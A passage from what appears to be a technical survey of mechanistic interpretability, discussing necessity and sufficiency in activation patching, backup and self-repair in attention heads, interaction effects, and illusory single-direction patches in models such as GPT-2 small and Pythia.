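### The AND gate and the OR gate

The two cases that illustrated the sign of the interaction are logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Here the inputs, m and b, are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt.

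| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (m = 1, b = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run (m = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with m restored (m = 1, b = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run with m corrupted (m = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring m | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from corrupting m | 1 | 0 |

Corrupting m in the clean run tests whether m is necessary to maintain the behaviour, because everything else still works. Restoring m in the corrupted run tests whether m is sufficient to restore the behaviour, since everything else remains corrupted (Heimersheim and Nanda). A researcher who only restores would miss m's role in the AND gate, and one who only corrupts would miss its role in the OR gate.

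In one of Pearl's examples, which has the structure of an OR gate, two riflemen fire if a court orders an execution, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. After the execution, PN for each shot is 0, because the prisoner would have died from the other one. PS is 1, because a shot fired without the order would also have killed him. A component that fails the test of necessity may still have helped produce the network's output, just as the shots killed the prisoner even though neither was necessary.

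If the clean and corrupted prompts are equally common, PNS is ½ for either gate (for the AND gate, ½ · 1 + ½ · 0). But m never passes both the corrupting and the restoring test on the same pair of prompts, so a joint rate like the one in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* would be 0. The results differ because PNS compares both values of m against one background, while the joint rate uses two.

### What a sufficient component has already received

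Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts are random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's vector breaks the completion, but the neuron is the only one of the four that can restore it by itself. The head cannot, because the neuron would still lack "Peace".

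Restoring the neuron works because its activation from the clean run already reflects the effects of the head and both words. Restoring any component also brings in the effects of everything upstream of it. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures both necessity and sufficiency, and interprets a high sufficiency score as a sign that the component is largely responsible for the model's prediction. That interpretation is safe only if the component does more than pass on its input.

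Other recent papers use "sufficiency" for different experiments. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studies a protein model, sets every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checks whether the behaviour remains. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) adds features to neutral inputs and measures whether a probe's decision changes, not whether the model's output does. The rest of the network is in a different state in each test (corrupted, zero or neutral), so an input to an AND gate could pass one test and fail another, depending on the value of the other input.

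### Searches that run only one test

Automated circuit searches mostly work by corrupting activations. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that corruption recovers all the inputs of an AND gate but not all those of an OR gate, while restoring activations does the reverse. Both methods find ADDER gates, the paper's term for gates whose inputs' contributions add up.

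A search that removes connections one at a time usually keeps only one input to an OR gate, because the output depends on that input once the other is gone. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but omits the model's second route to it.

Each of the two usual tests of a whole circuit can pass a circuit that omits some of the relevant inputs. One test corrupts everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. The smallest circuit that passes includes both inputs of every AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The other test removes the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The smallest circuit that passes this test includes both inputs of every OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

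Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search. They assign connections found only by corrupting to AND gates, those found only by restoring to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one has a lower cut-off, it will keep some weak ADDER connections that the other drops, and these will be wrongly assigned to AND or OR gates.

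### Necessary for what, and compared with what?

A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, so PN is 1 for each. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) uses PS to explain why people name the match as the cause. Suppose oxygen is present 99.9% of the time, and someone strikes a match 0.1% of the time, independently of the oxygen. When there is no match and no fire, striking a match would start a fire with probability 0.999. When there is no oxygen and no fire, adding oxygen would start one with probability 0.001. The rule for fire is an AND gate, which is symmetric in match and oxygen, so the difference in PS comes entirely from how common each is.

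If every task relies on an early MLP layer, setting that layer to zero stops the model from choosing "Mary" over "John", but it also stops the model from doing almost anything else. The layer is necessary for the choice but does not explain it. Replacing the layer's activations with those from a corrupted prompt of the same form largely avoids this problem, because it preserves whatever both prompts need in the same way.

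Whether a component is necessary also always depends on what replaces its output. A component that outputs 3 on every prompt, like the one in the section on baselines, may be necessary compared with zero, but it can't be necessary compared with its own output on another prompt, which is also 3.

Many components are necessary for a model to reach a given score but not for it to give the right answer. Of the corruptions Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, that of head 8.6 did the most damage, but it removed only about a third of GPT-2 small's usual logit difference, so the model would still prefer "Mary" on a typical prompt. Head 8.6 is often necessary if the behaviour is defined as "a logit difference above 3", but if it is defined as "choosing the right name", perhaps no single head is necessary on most prompts, although the model clearly needs some of them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend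 a continuous score for finding components but accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit, because getting the answer right is what ultimately matters.

Necessity is also not transitive, so A can be necessary for B, and B for C, without A being necessary for C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Without the boulder the hiker would not have ducked, and without ducking the hiker would have died, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Likewise, even if the Name Movers depend on the S-Inhibition Heads, and these depend on the heads that detect the repeated name, the detecting heads may not be necessary for the answer. To find out, a researcher has to corrupt them and check whether the answer changes. Mueller expects failures of transitivity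 to be common in networks, because information rarely has to pass through any one neuron or head.

### Specificity and the double dissociation

A component can be necessary for a behaviour only because the model needs it for almost everything. Researchers usually test for this by checking whether corrupting the component impairs that behaviour and leaves others intact. If zeroing an MLP layer stops the model from predicting the right name but also ruins its arithmetic and ordinary prose, we learn little about how the model handles names.

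Removing a component may break one task but not another only because the first task is harder. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on p + q, where p and q are each 1. Task A needs a total of at least 2, and task B needs at least 1. Removing p then breaks task A but not task B, even though p contributes the same amount to both.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they infer the organisation of the brain from injuries. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage at one site impairs task A but not task B, and damage at another site does the reverse. For example, the patient H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally but could not form lasting new memories, whereas K.F. could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. Task difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, because each patient was impaired on the task that the other performed normally. A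 researcher can look for the same pattern in a network by corrupting two components in turn and testing the same two behaviours each time.

A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate machinery. Suppose task A depends on 2p + q and task B on p + 2q, p and q are again 1, and each task needs a score of at least 2. Setting p to 0 makes only task A fail, and setting q to 0 makes only task B fail, even though both tasks use both components.

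| | Task A (2p + q) | Task B (p + 2q) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3, succeeds | 3, succeeds |
| p removed | 1, fails | 2, succeeds |
| q removed | 2, succeeds | 1, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, even though both tasks use both components. The scores show the sharing, because removing p also lowers task B's score by a point. This overlap would not be visible if we reported only successes and failures.

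Researchers can also show that damage has a specific effect only relative to the behaviours they have tested, and nobody can test everything a language model does. Network researchers have an advantage over neuropsychologists because they can choose where to do the damage. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and a researcher who searches them all for a double dissociation may find some by chance. A pair chosen on one set of prompts therefore needs to be tested on another.

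### Does necessity need counterfactual evidence?

Joshi and colleagues, who sort causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual, argue that patching supports only a claim of sufficiency. In their account, a patching experiment shows that changing a set of components S shifts the model's average output. Papers then tend to call S *the* mechanism, which implies that S is necessary and that nothing else would do. But necessity is a claim about a particular prompt x₀:

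y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀).

That is, the output on this prompt would have differed if S had been zero. They class this as a counterfactual, which needs stronger evidence than an intervention provides.

Pearl's example of a bet on a fair coin shows that average effects do not determine PN. A player wins a dollar for guessing the side correctly and otherwise loses one. Either bet wins half the time, so a randomised experiment finds that the choice of bet has no average effect. Yet a player who has just won would have lost with the other bet, so PN is 1. If the bookmaker instead ignores the bets and lets the coin alone decide who wins, the experiment gives the same frequencies, but PN is 0. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the general limits on what such data can show. Here the experiment allows any PNS from 0 to 0.5, and they prove that narrowing this range requires further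 assumptions.

The experiment fails because it averages over the coin. In a network, the prompt corresponds to the coin, and the researcher can hold it fixed. Running x₀ once normally and once with S set to zero gives both sides of the inequality. Joshi and colleagues are therefore asking for an ordinary ablation, recorded for one prompt instead of averaged over many. Pearl allows that we may be able to infer a counterfactual from an intervention when the outcome is a deterministic function of the action, but not when the result is an average over a population or over unmeasured factors. Running a network on a single prompt fits the deterministic case because the network has no unmeasured factors.

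Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Joshi and colleagues describe a patch as sufficient to change the output. But if replacing a component's value is sufficient to remove an answer, the original value was necessary for that answer, compared with the replacement. Joshi and colleagues also endorse testing in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap.

Their objection does hold against papers that report only averages, because opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out, as they do when the player switches bets.

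In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Their scheme counts activation patching as interventional evidence, so some of these claims might match the evidence if the papers reported necessity for each prompt, but claims to have found *the* circuit would still be too strong.

### What a rerun does not settle

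Whether a component counts as necessary depends on what the researcher holds fixed when rerunning the network. Suppose the output is y = m + c, where a later component computes c = 2 − m. In the clean run, m is 2, c is 0 and y is 2. If the researcher sets m to 0 and lets c recompute, c rises to 2 and y stays at 2, so m was not necessary by this test. If the researcher also keeps c at 0, y falls to 0, so m was necessary by this second test. The first test shows what the network would do if m failed, and the second shows what m contributed to the clean run. Both results are exact, and real networks contain parts that compensate in this way, so the choice matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching a transformer gives the intended counterfactual, and they name the residual stream as one place where it may not.

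A component can be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour without being the only component responsible for it. Suppose a network copies its input to component m, then m to component k, then k to the output, with no other path from input to output. Corrupting either m or k breaks the behaviour, and restoring either brings it back. Both are therefore necessary and sufficient on every prompt, and neither is solely responsible.

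To show that a set of components is the only sufficient one, a researcher has to rule out the alternatives in a stated class. In GPT-2 small, that means testing 144 candidates for single heads and 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, for sets of heads. Chen and colleagues note that testing combinations could in theory uncover every complete OR gate, but the number of combinations makes an exhaustive search impractical.

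## Backup components and the removal of groups

The three Name Movers in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Removing a component can have almost no effect even when that component produces the behaviour on an ordinary run, because later components may behave differently once it is gone.

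### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long studied cases like this. In an example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood, her throw preempts his. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw in both versions, but in the second her throw clearly caused the break.

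David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the test that patching applies: E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but isn't required, because C also causes E if a chain of dependences leads from one to the other. Suppose Billy will throw only if Suzy doesn't. Once she throws and he puts his rock down, the breaking depends on her rock being in the air, which depends on her throw, so her throw is a cause. There is no such chain when both throw and her rock arrives first, because Billy's rock is on its way throughout, so the breaking never depends on hers. The theory can also count too many things as causes, since a chain runs from the rolling boulder to the hiker's survival.

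Similarly, in a transformer, a Name Mover head adds a vector to the residual stream, and later heads respond to it. If a researcher subtracts that vector after the last layer, no component can compensate, and the output loses everything the vector supplied. Researchers call this loss the head's direct effect, or direct contribution.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, in its 2005 version, tests for dependence against a changed background. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

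1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some other value x′, and some set of variables W held at values w, the outcome would not have occurred with X = x′. With X = x it must still occur while W, or any part of W, is held at w, even if some of the remaining variables are frozen at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

To test Suzy's throw in the preemption case, we hold "Billy's rock hits the bottle" at its actual value, which is no. Without her throw the bottle now survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the second condition even if we choose a background in which Suzy doesn't throw, because the bottle survives his throw when we also hold "Billy's rock hits the bottle" at no. In the overdetermined case, the definition lets us cancel one throw to test the other, so each counts as a cause. Halpern's later version allows only actual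 values in the background, so the two throws together are a cause but neither is a cause by itself.

For a network, the corresponding experiment removes a component while holding possible backups at their clean activations.

### What single removals miss

Mueller argues that searches which patch one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each output 1, and a later neuron adds their outputs but can't go above 1.2. Removing either neuron lowers the result from 1.2 to 1.0, while removing both lowers it to 0. A search with a cut-off of 0.3 would discard both neurons, because removing either one changes the result by only 0.2. The two neurons need not do the same job. In Mueller's example, one detects geographical terms and the other political terms, and both activate a neuron that predicts country names. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set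 of prompts.

Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination. A search finds the active component, and removing that component reveals the backup. With overdetermination, neither component stands out, so the researcher doesn't know where to begin. Mueller adds that searches may not miss components at random, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others.

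How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller cites evidence that heavily pruned networks lose little performance, but acknowledges that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add together, so each component still has a measurable effect.

### Three searches for self-repair

The Backup Name Movers are the eight heads that had the largest direct effect on the logits after Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Movers. On ordinary prompts, four of them behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare components.

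In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance to the model's top answer on 1,209 factual prompts, first by the layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit, and second by how far the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The second number should be at least as large as the first, since replacing a layer's output also removes what it contributes to later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

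Later layers compensated when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an earlier one. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not required for self-repair, though it may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

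Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary training text, using a million tokens for many of their models. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. It was usually incomplete and very noisy. On some tokens, removing the head raised the logit. For some heads with large contributions, the size of the contribution was a poor predictor of how far the logit fell.

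Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit discovery is limited, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should stand out even if their measured effects shrink. This is reasonable on average, but a leading component, such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, can still look minor when researchers only corrupt it.

### Is it really a backup?

Some self-repair involves no response from any component. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, because components that support the same answer often write in similar directions. The new divisor S′ is then smaller, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

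change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough. Zero ablation can make the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on every token they examined when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and on 91% of tokens when they used resampled activations. The logit difference should be less affected, since multiplying a difference of 3.5 by 1.02 adds only 0.07.

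Self-repair also occurs when removing a component stops later components from opposing it. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the subtraction stops too. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in final MLP layers, with different neurons active on different text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies attention heads in GPT-2 small that behave similarly, the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. To calculate each later head's share of the repair, the paper compares the head's contribution before the Name Movers are removed, x_c, with its contribution afterwards, y_c. The share is (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i).

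Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a release of influences that were already present. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they set it to a strength λ, where 1 is the clean value, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. A component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength should follow a straight line,

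contribution = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate ones with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the task with Mary and John also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

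This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out backups. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 on a clean run and 1 when the signal is gone. Most people would call that a backup, and it fits the line perfectly. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited, but they swapped activations instead of deleting them and warn that the result does not carry over to deletion.

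Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the repair into its parts in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, choosing how much to remove so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8. The table shows four of the models, with all values in units of the logit difference. For the last column, they repeated the removal while holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their clean activations.

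| Model | Contribution removed | Repaired by weaker suppression | Repaired by other components | Repaired by normalisation | Remaining loss | Loss with responses held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

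Removing the retrieval heads from the 410M model slightly improved the score, so in an ordinary removal test they would appear to do nothing useful. But when the responses are held fixed, as in Halpern and Pearl's test, the loss is 0.73.

The mix of causes behind the repair varies too much for one general figure. Weaker suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model and none in the 1B model, where a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other attention heads. Holding that head fixed raised the loss by only 0.10, but holding the suppressing heads fixed as well raised it by more than 1. Apparently the suppressing heads compensate when the backup head is held fixed.

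The larger models repaired less, with the 12B model replacing only about a third of the removed contribution. Its backups still mattered, since holding 34 of them fixed raised the loss by 0.30. Repair also occurs without deletion. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410M model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

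Evidence from vision also suggests that compensation is more than a general reaction to disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block with applying disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed, and finds that compensation depends on the block's content.

It is still unclear why a network would have backups. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer reduces the error left in the prediction that the residual stream holds so far. A later head that can copy names would then do so only if the name were still missing. In support, they report that the Backup Name Movers copy names on some ordinary text, and start copying on this task when given the stream that the Name Movers read. However, the network doesn't seem to compensate when Induction or Previous Token Heads are removed, which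 is evidence against the idea.

### Removing two components together

To test whether one component covers for another, a researcher can remove both. Let E(A) be the loss in output from corrupting A in a clean run, and E(A, B) the loss from corrupting A and B together. Their cross-component interaction is

xINT(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B).

For the two neurons with a ceiling of 1.2, the pairwise interaction is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8, the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. If A instead affects the output only through B, and removing either reduces the output by 1, removing both also reduces it by 1 and the interaction is −1. The interaction also equals the change in A's effect once B is removed. Unlike a single component's interaction with the rest of the network, the pairwise interaction identifies which other component is involved.

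Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much corrupting each supposed backup head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference, first in the intact network and then after they had corrupted all three Name Movers. The table shows the results. A negative number means that corrupting the head raises the logit difference.

| Head | Name Movers intact | Name Movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Backup 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
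| Backup 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Backup 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Backup 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Backup 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Backup 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Backup 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Backup 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Negative Name Mover 10.7 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 barely change, although they are among the four that behave most like Name Movers. They seem to copy the name alongside the Name Movers rather than replace them. Head 10.7, which nobody labelled a backup, changes by far the most, going from lowering the model's preference for "Mary" to slightly raising it. It may therefore contribute more to self-repair on this task than any other head.

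A positive cross-component interaction can mean that one component depends on another rather than substituting for it. For example, head 10.7 depends on the S-Inhibition Head 8.6. Corrupting head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, which counts as a positive interaction of 0.63.

The clearest case of overlap comes from the task of choosing a later year. Corrupting the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374, and corrupting the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This is a mild form of the redundancy that concerns Mueller, and each MLP still shows an effect when tested separately.

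The same formula applies to groups. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit for Mary and John lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The larger corruption did less damage for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. When the circuit is intact, corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises it by about 1.08, because these heads push the output towards "John" in that case.

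The model's usual logit difference between the two names is about 3.5. Corrupting every head brings it close to zero, as one would expect if no head carries information about the names. Corrupting only the circuit makes the difference negative, so the model favours the wrong answer. The heads left running cause this extra damage, so reading 4.75 as the circuit's own contribution would overstate it.

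### Too many subsets

Measuring pairs of components is not enough either. If any one of three components can produce the behaviour, removing one or two of them has no effect, while removing all three has an effect of 1. The individual effects and pairwise interactions are all 0, and only the interaction among all three is 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more of them.

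A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets. The 26 heads of the circuit have about 67 million. GPT-2 small has 487,344 ways to choose just three heads, and larger models have thousands of heads. Researchers therefore use shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Remove the components already found, then test the others again one at a time | Redundant sets in which the first search found no member |
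| Restore components in corrupted runs as well as corrupting them in clean runs | Components that need other clean components in order to act |
| Remove whole groups with the same function | Redundancy between groups, and any group whose function nobody has identified |
| Build up a set greedily, adding whichever component has the largest effect at each step | Sets in which no first step has any effect, like the three components above |
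| Measure direct contributions instead of removing anything | Components that act through later ones, such as the S-Inhibition Heads |
| Shortlist components whose weights read strongly from the one removed | Indirect routes, and whether the component opposes or supports the signal |

Ahmad and colleagues found that, across their 81 directions, a score computed from the weights alone had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the response, so it could also reduce the number of runs needed.

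Whether a circuit looks complete can depend on which subsets of its heads are tested. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if their circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, removing any subset of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. A large gap would mean that the model has backup components outside the circuit. They could not test all 67 million subsets, so they tried ten random ones, each functional group, and ten built greedily to maximise the gap. The random subsets and the functional groups gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, mostly from sets of heads that cut across the functional groups and had no obvious interpretation.

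## Effects that the intervention itself creates

Backup heads can make a component look less important than it is on an ordinary run. An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is, by sending a signal along a route that the network does not normally use. Setting an activation can therefore change the output even if that activation is not what changes the output on ordinary runs.

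The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction inside a component. They do this because a head or an MLP layer carries many signals at once, and a concept often corresponds to a direction that cuts across neurons. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ the activation in the source run, and v a direction of length one, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

Only the part of h along v changes.

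### A direction that works when the whole does not

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can mislead. Suppose a component's activation is (a, b). Only a varies with the input, and the output equals b. The clean run gives (1, 0) and the source run gives (−1, 0). Along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, these two activations have the values 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. The patched activation is therefore

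(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

| Patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| a only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| b only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the direction of a "disconnected" because changing a has no effect downstream. They call the direction of b "dormant" because changing b could affect the output, but b never varies on ordinary inputs. The two prompts have different values along the diagonal because they differ in a. Patching along the diagonal uses that difference to change b, which affects the output, but no ordinary prompt produces this change in b.

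### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

In the circuit for Mary and John, the layer 8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads, which signal the name position to avoid, and the Name Movers, but it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. They patched between prompts that began "Mary and John" and prompts that began "John and Mary", and tested the direction on new names and sentence templates. They then repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the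 model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the last token | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three Name Movers do not respond to it when they direct their attention.)

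In the MLP, patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. This effect mostly vanished without the direction's disconnected part, as it would in the example with (a, b). The direction in the residual stream passed both comparisons, so the same search method can also find a direction that the network uses.

The same failure occurs with factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers found that patching along certain MLP directions made the model give another landmark's city, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that, over a range of layers, the ROME edits described in the section on localisation are nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part from those directions, the edits stopped working. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues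 could edit facts at almost any layer, since an edit can activate a dormant pathway through an MLP that never stored the fact.

The MLP result could also mean that the component contains two real signals that always cancel, since the two diagonals in the table of patches have effects of −1 and 1. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because nobody has a definition of the true explanation to check against. They consider it unlikely because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction's existence doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

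### Illusion, or a fact about the network?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as facts about how networks work, which a good method should be able to discover.

Part of the dispute concerns a toy network in the original paper. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Since the second value is always 0, the output equals x and comes entirely from the third value. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal of the first two values changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 5. Patching the third value also gives 5.

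Wu and colleagues take the third value, which both sides regard as genuine, and remove its disconnected part, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the change from 1 to 5, so the test for illusions seems to reject a genuine direction. But this figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, the patch gives 5, the full change. Wu and colleagues expected the rescaling to make the loss larger. Their conclusion about the toy network still holds, because the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal and so cannot distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. In a real transformer, the same rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the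 residual stream.

The other objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction switched the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component matters if intervening on it consistently removes half of the difference, even if this never changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also object that each factual direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce the answer it was trained to produce.

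Both groups conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, the direction it found switched the answer on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They are right that the patch shows how later layers would respond to an unusual input. But a researcher who patches to find where a model tracks name position is making a claim about ordinary runs, and Makelov and colleagues show that a successful patch along one direction is not enough to support that claim.

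### Why learned directions overshoot

Stricter scores and new test prompts do not remove the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares DAS with patching the whole state at the same place. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state must reproduce the total effect exactly. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction at that state moved the answer three times as far on test pairs as patching the whole state did. DAS also had effects at places inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

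They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back, as the two diagonals do. If θ is the angle between the direction in which the state changes and the direction to which the output responds, and both are the same for all pairs of prompts, then the best single direction has

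½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. This is about 1.2 at 45° and 3.4 at 80°. At 90°, as in the example with (a, b), the whole has no effect and the ratio has no limit.

The usual training objective for DAS favours these directions because it rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the total effect instead, its effect at the last state came close to that target across fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the objective. A benchmark that ranks methods by how large their effects are will still rank a method higher for this excess.

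By this standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2 small overshoots, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. But patching the whole stream was enough to reverse the model's preference, so the conclusion that the signal passes through the stream does not depend on the overshoot.

### Activations that the network never produces

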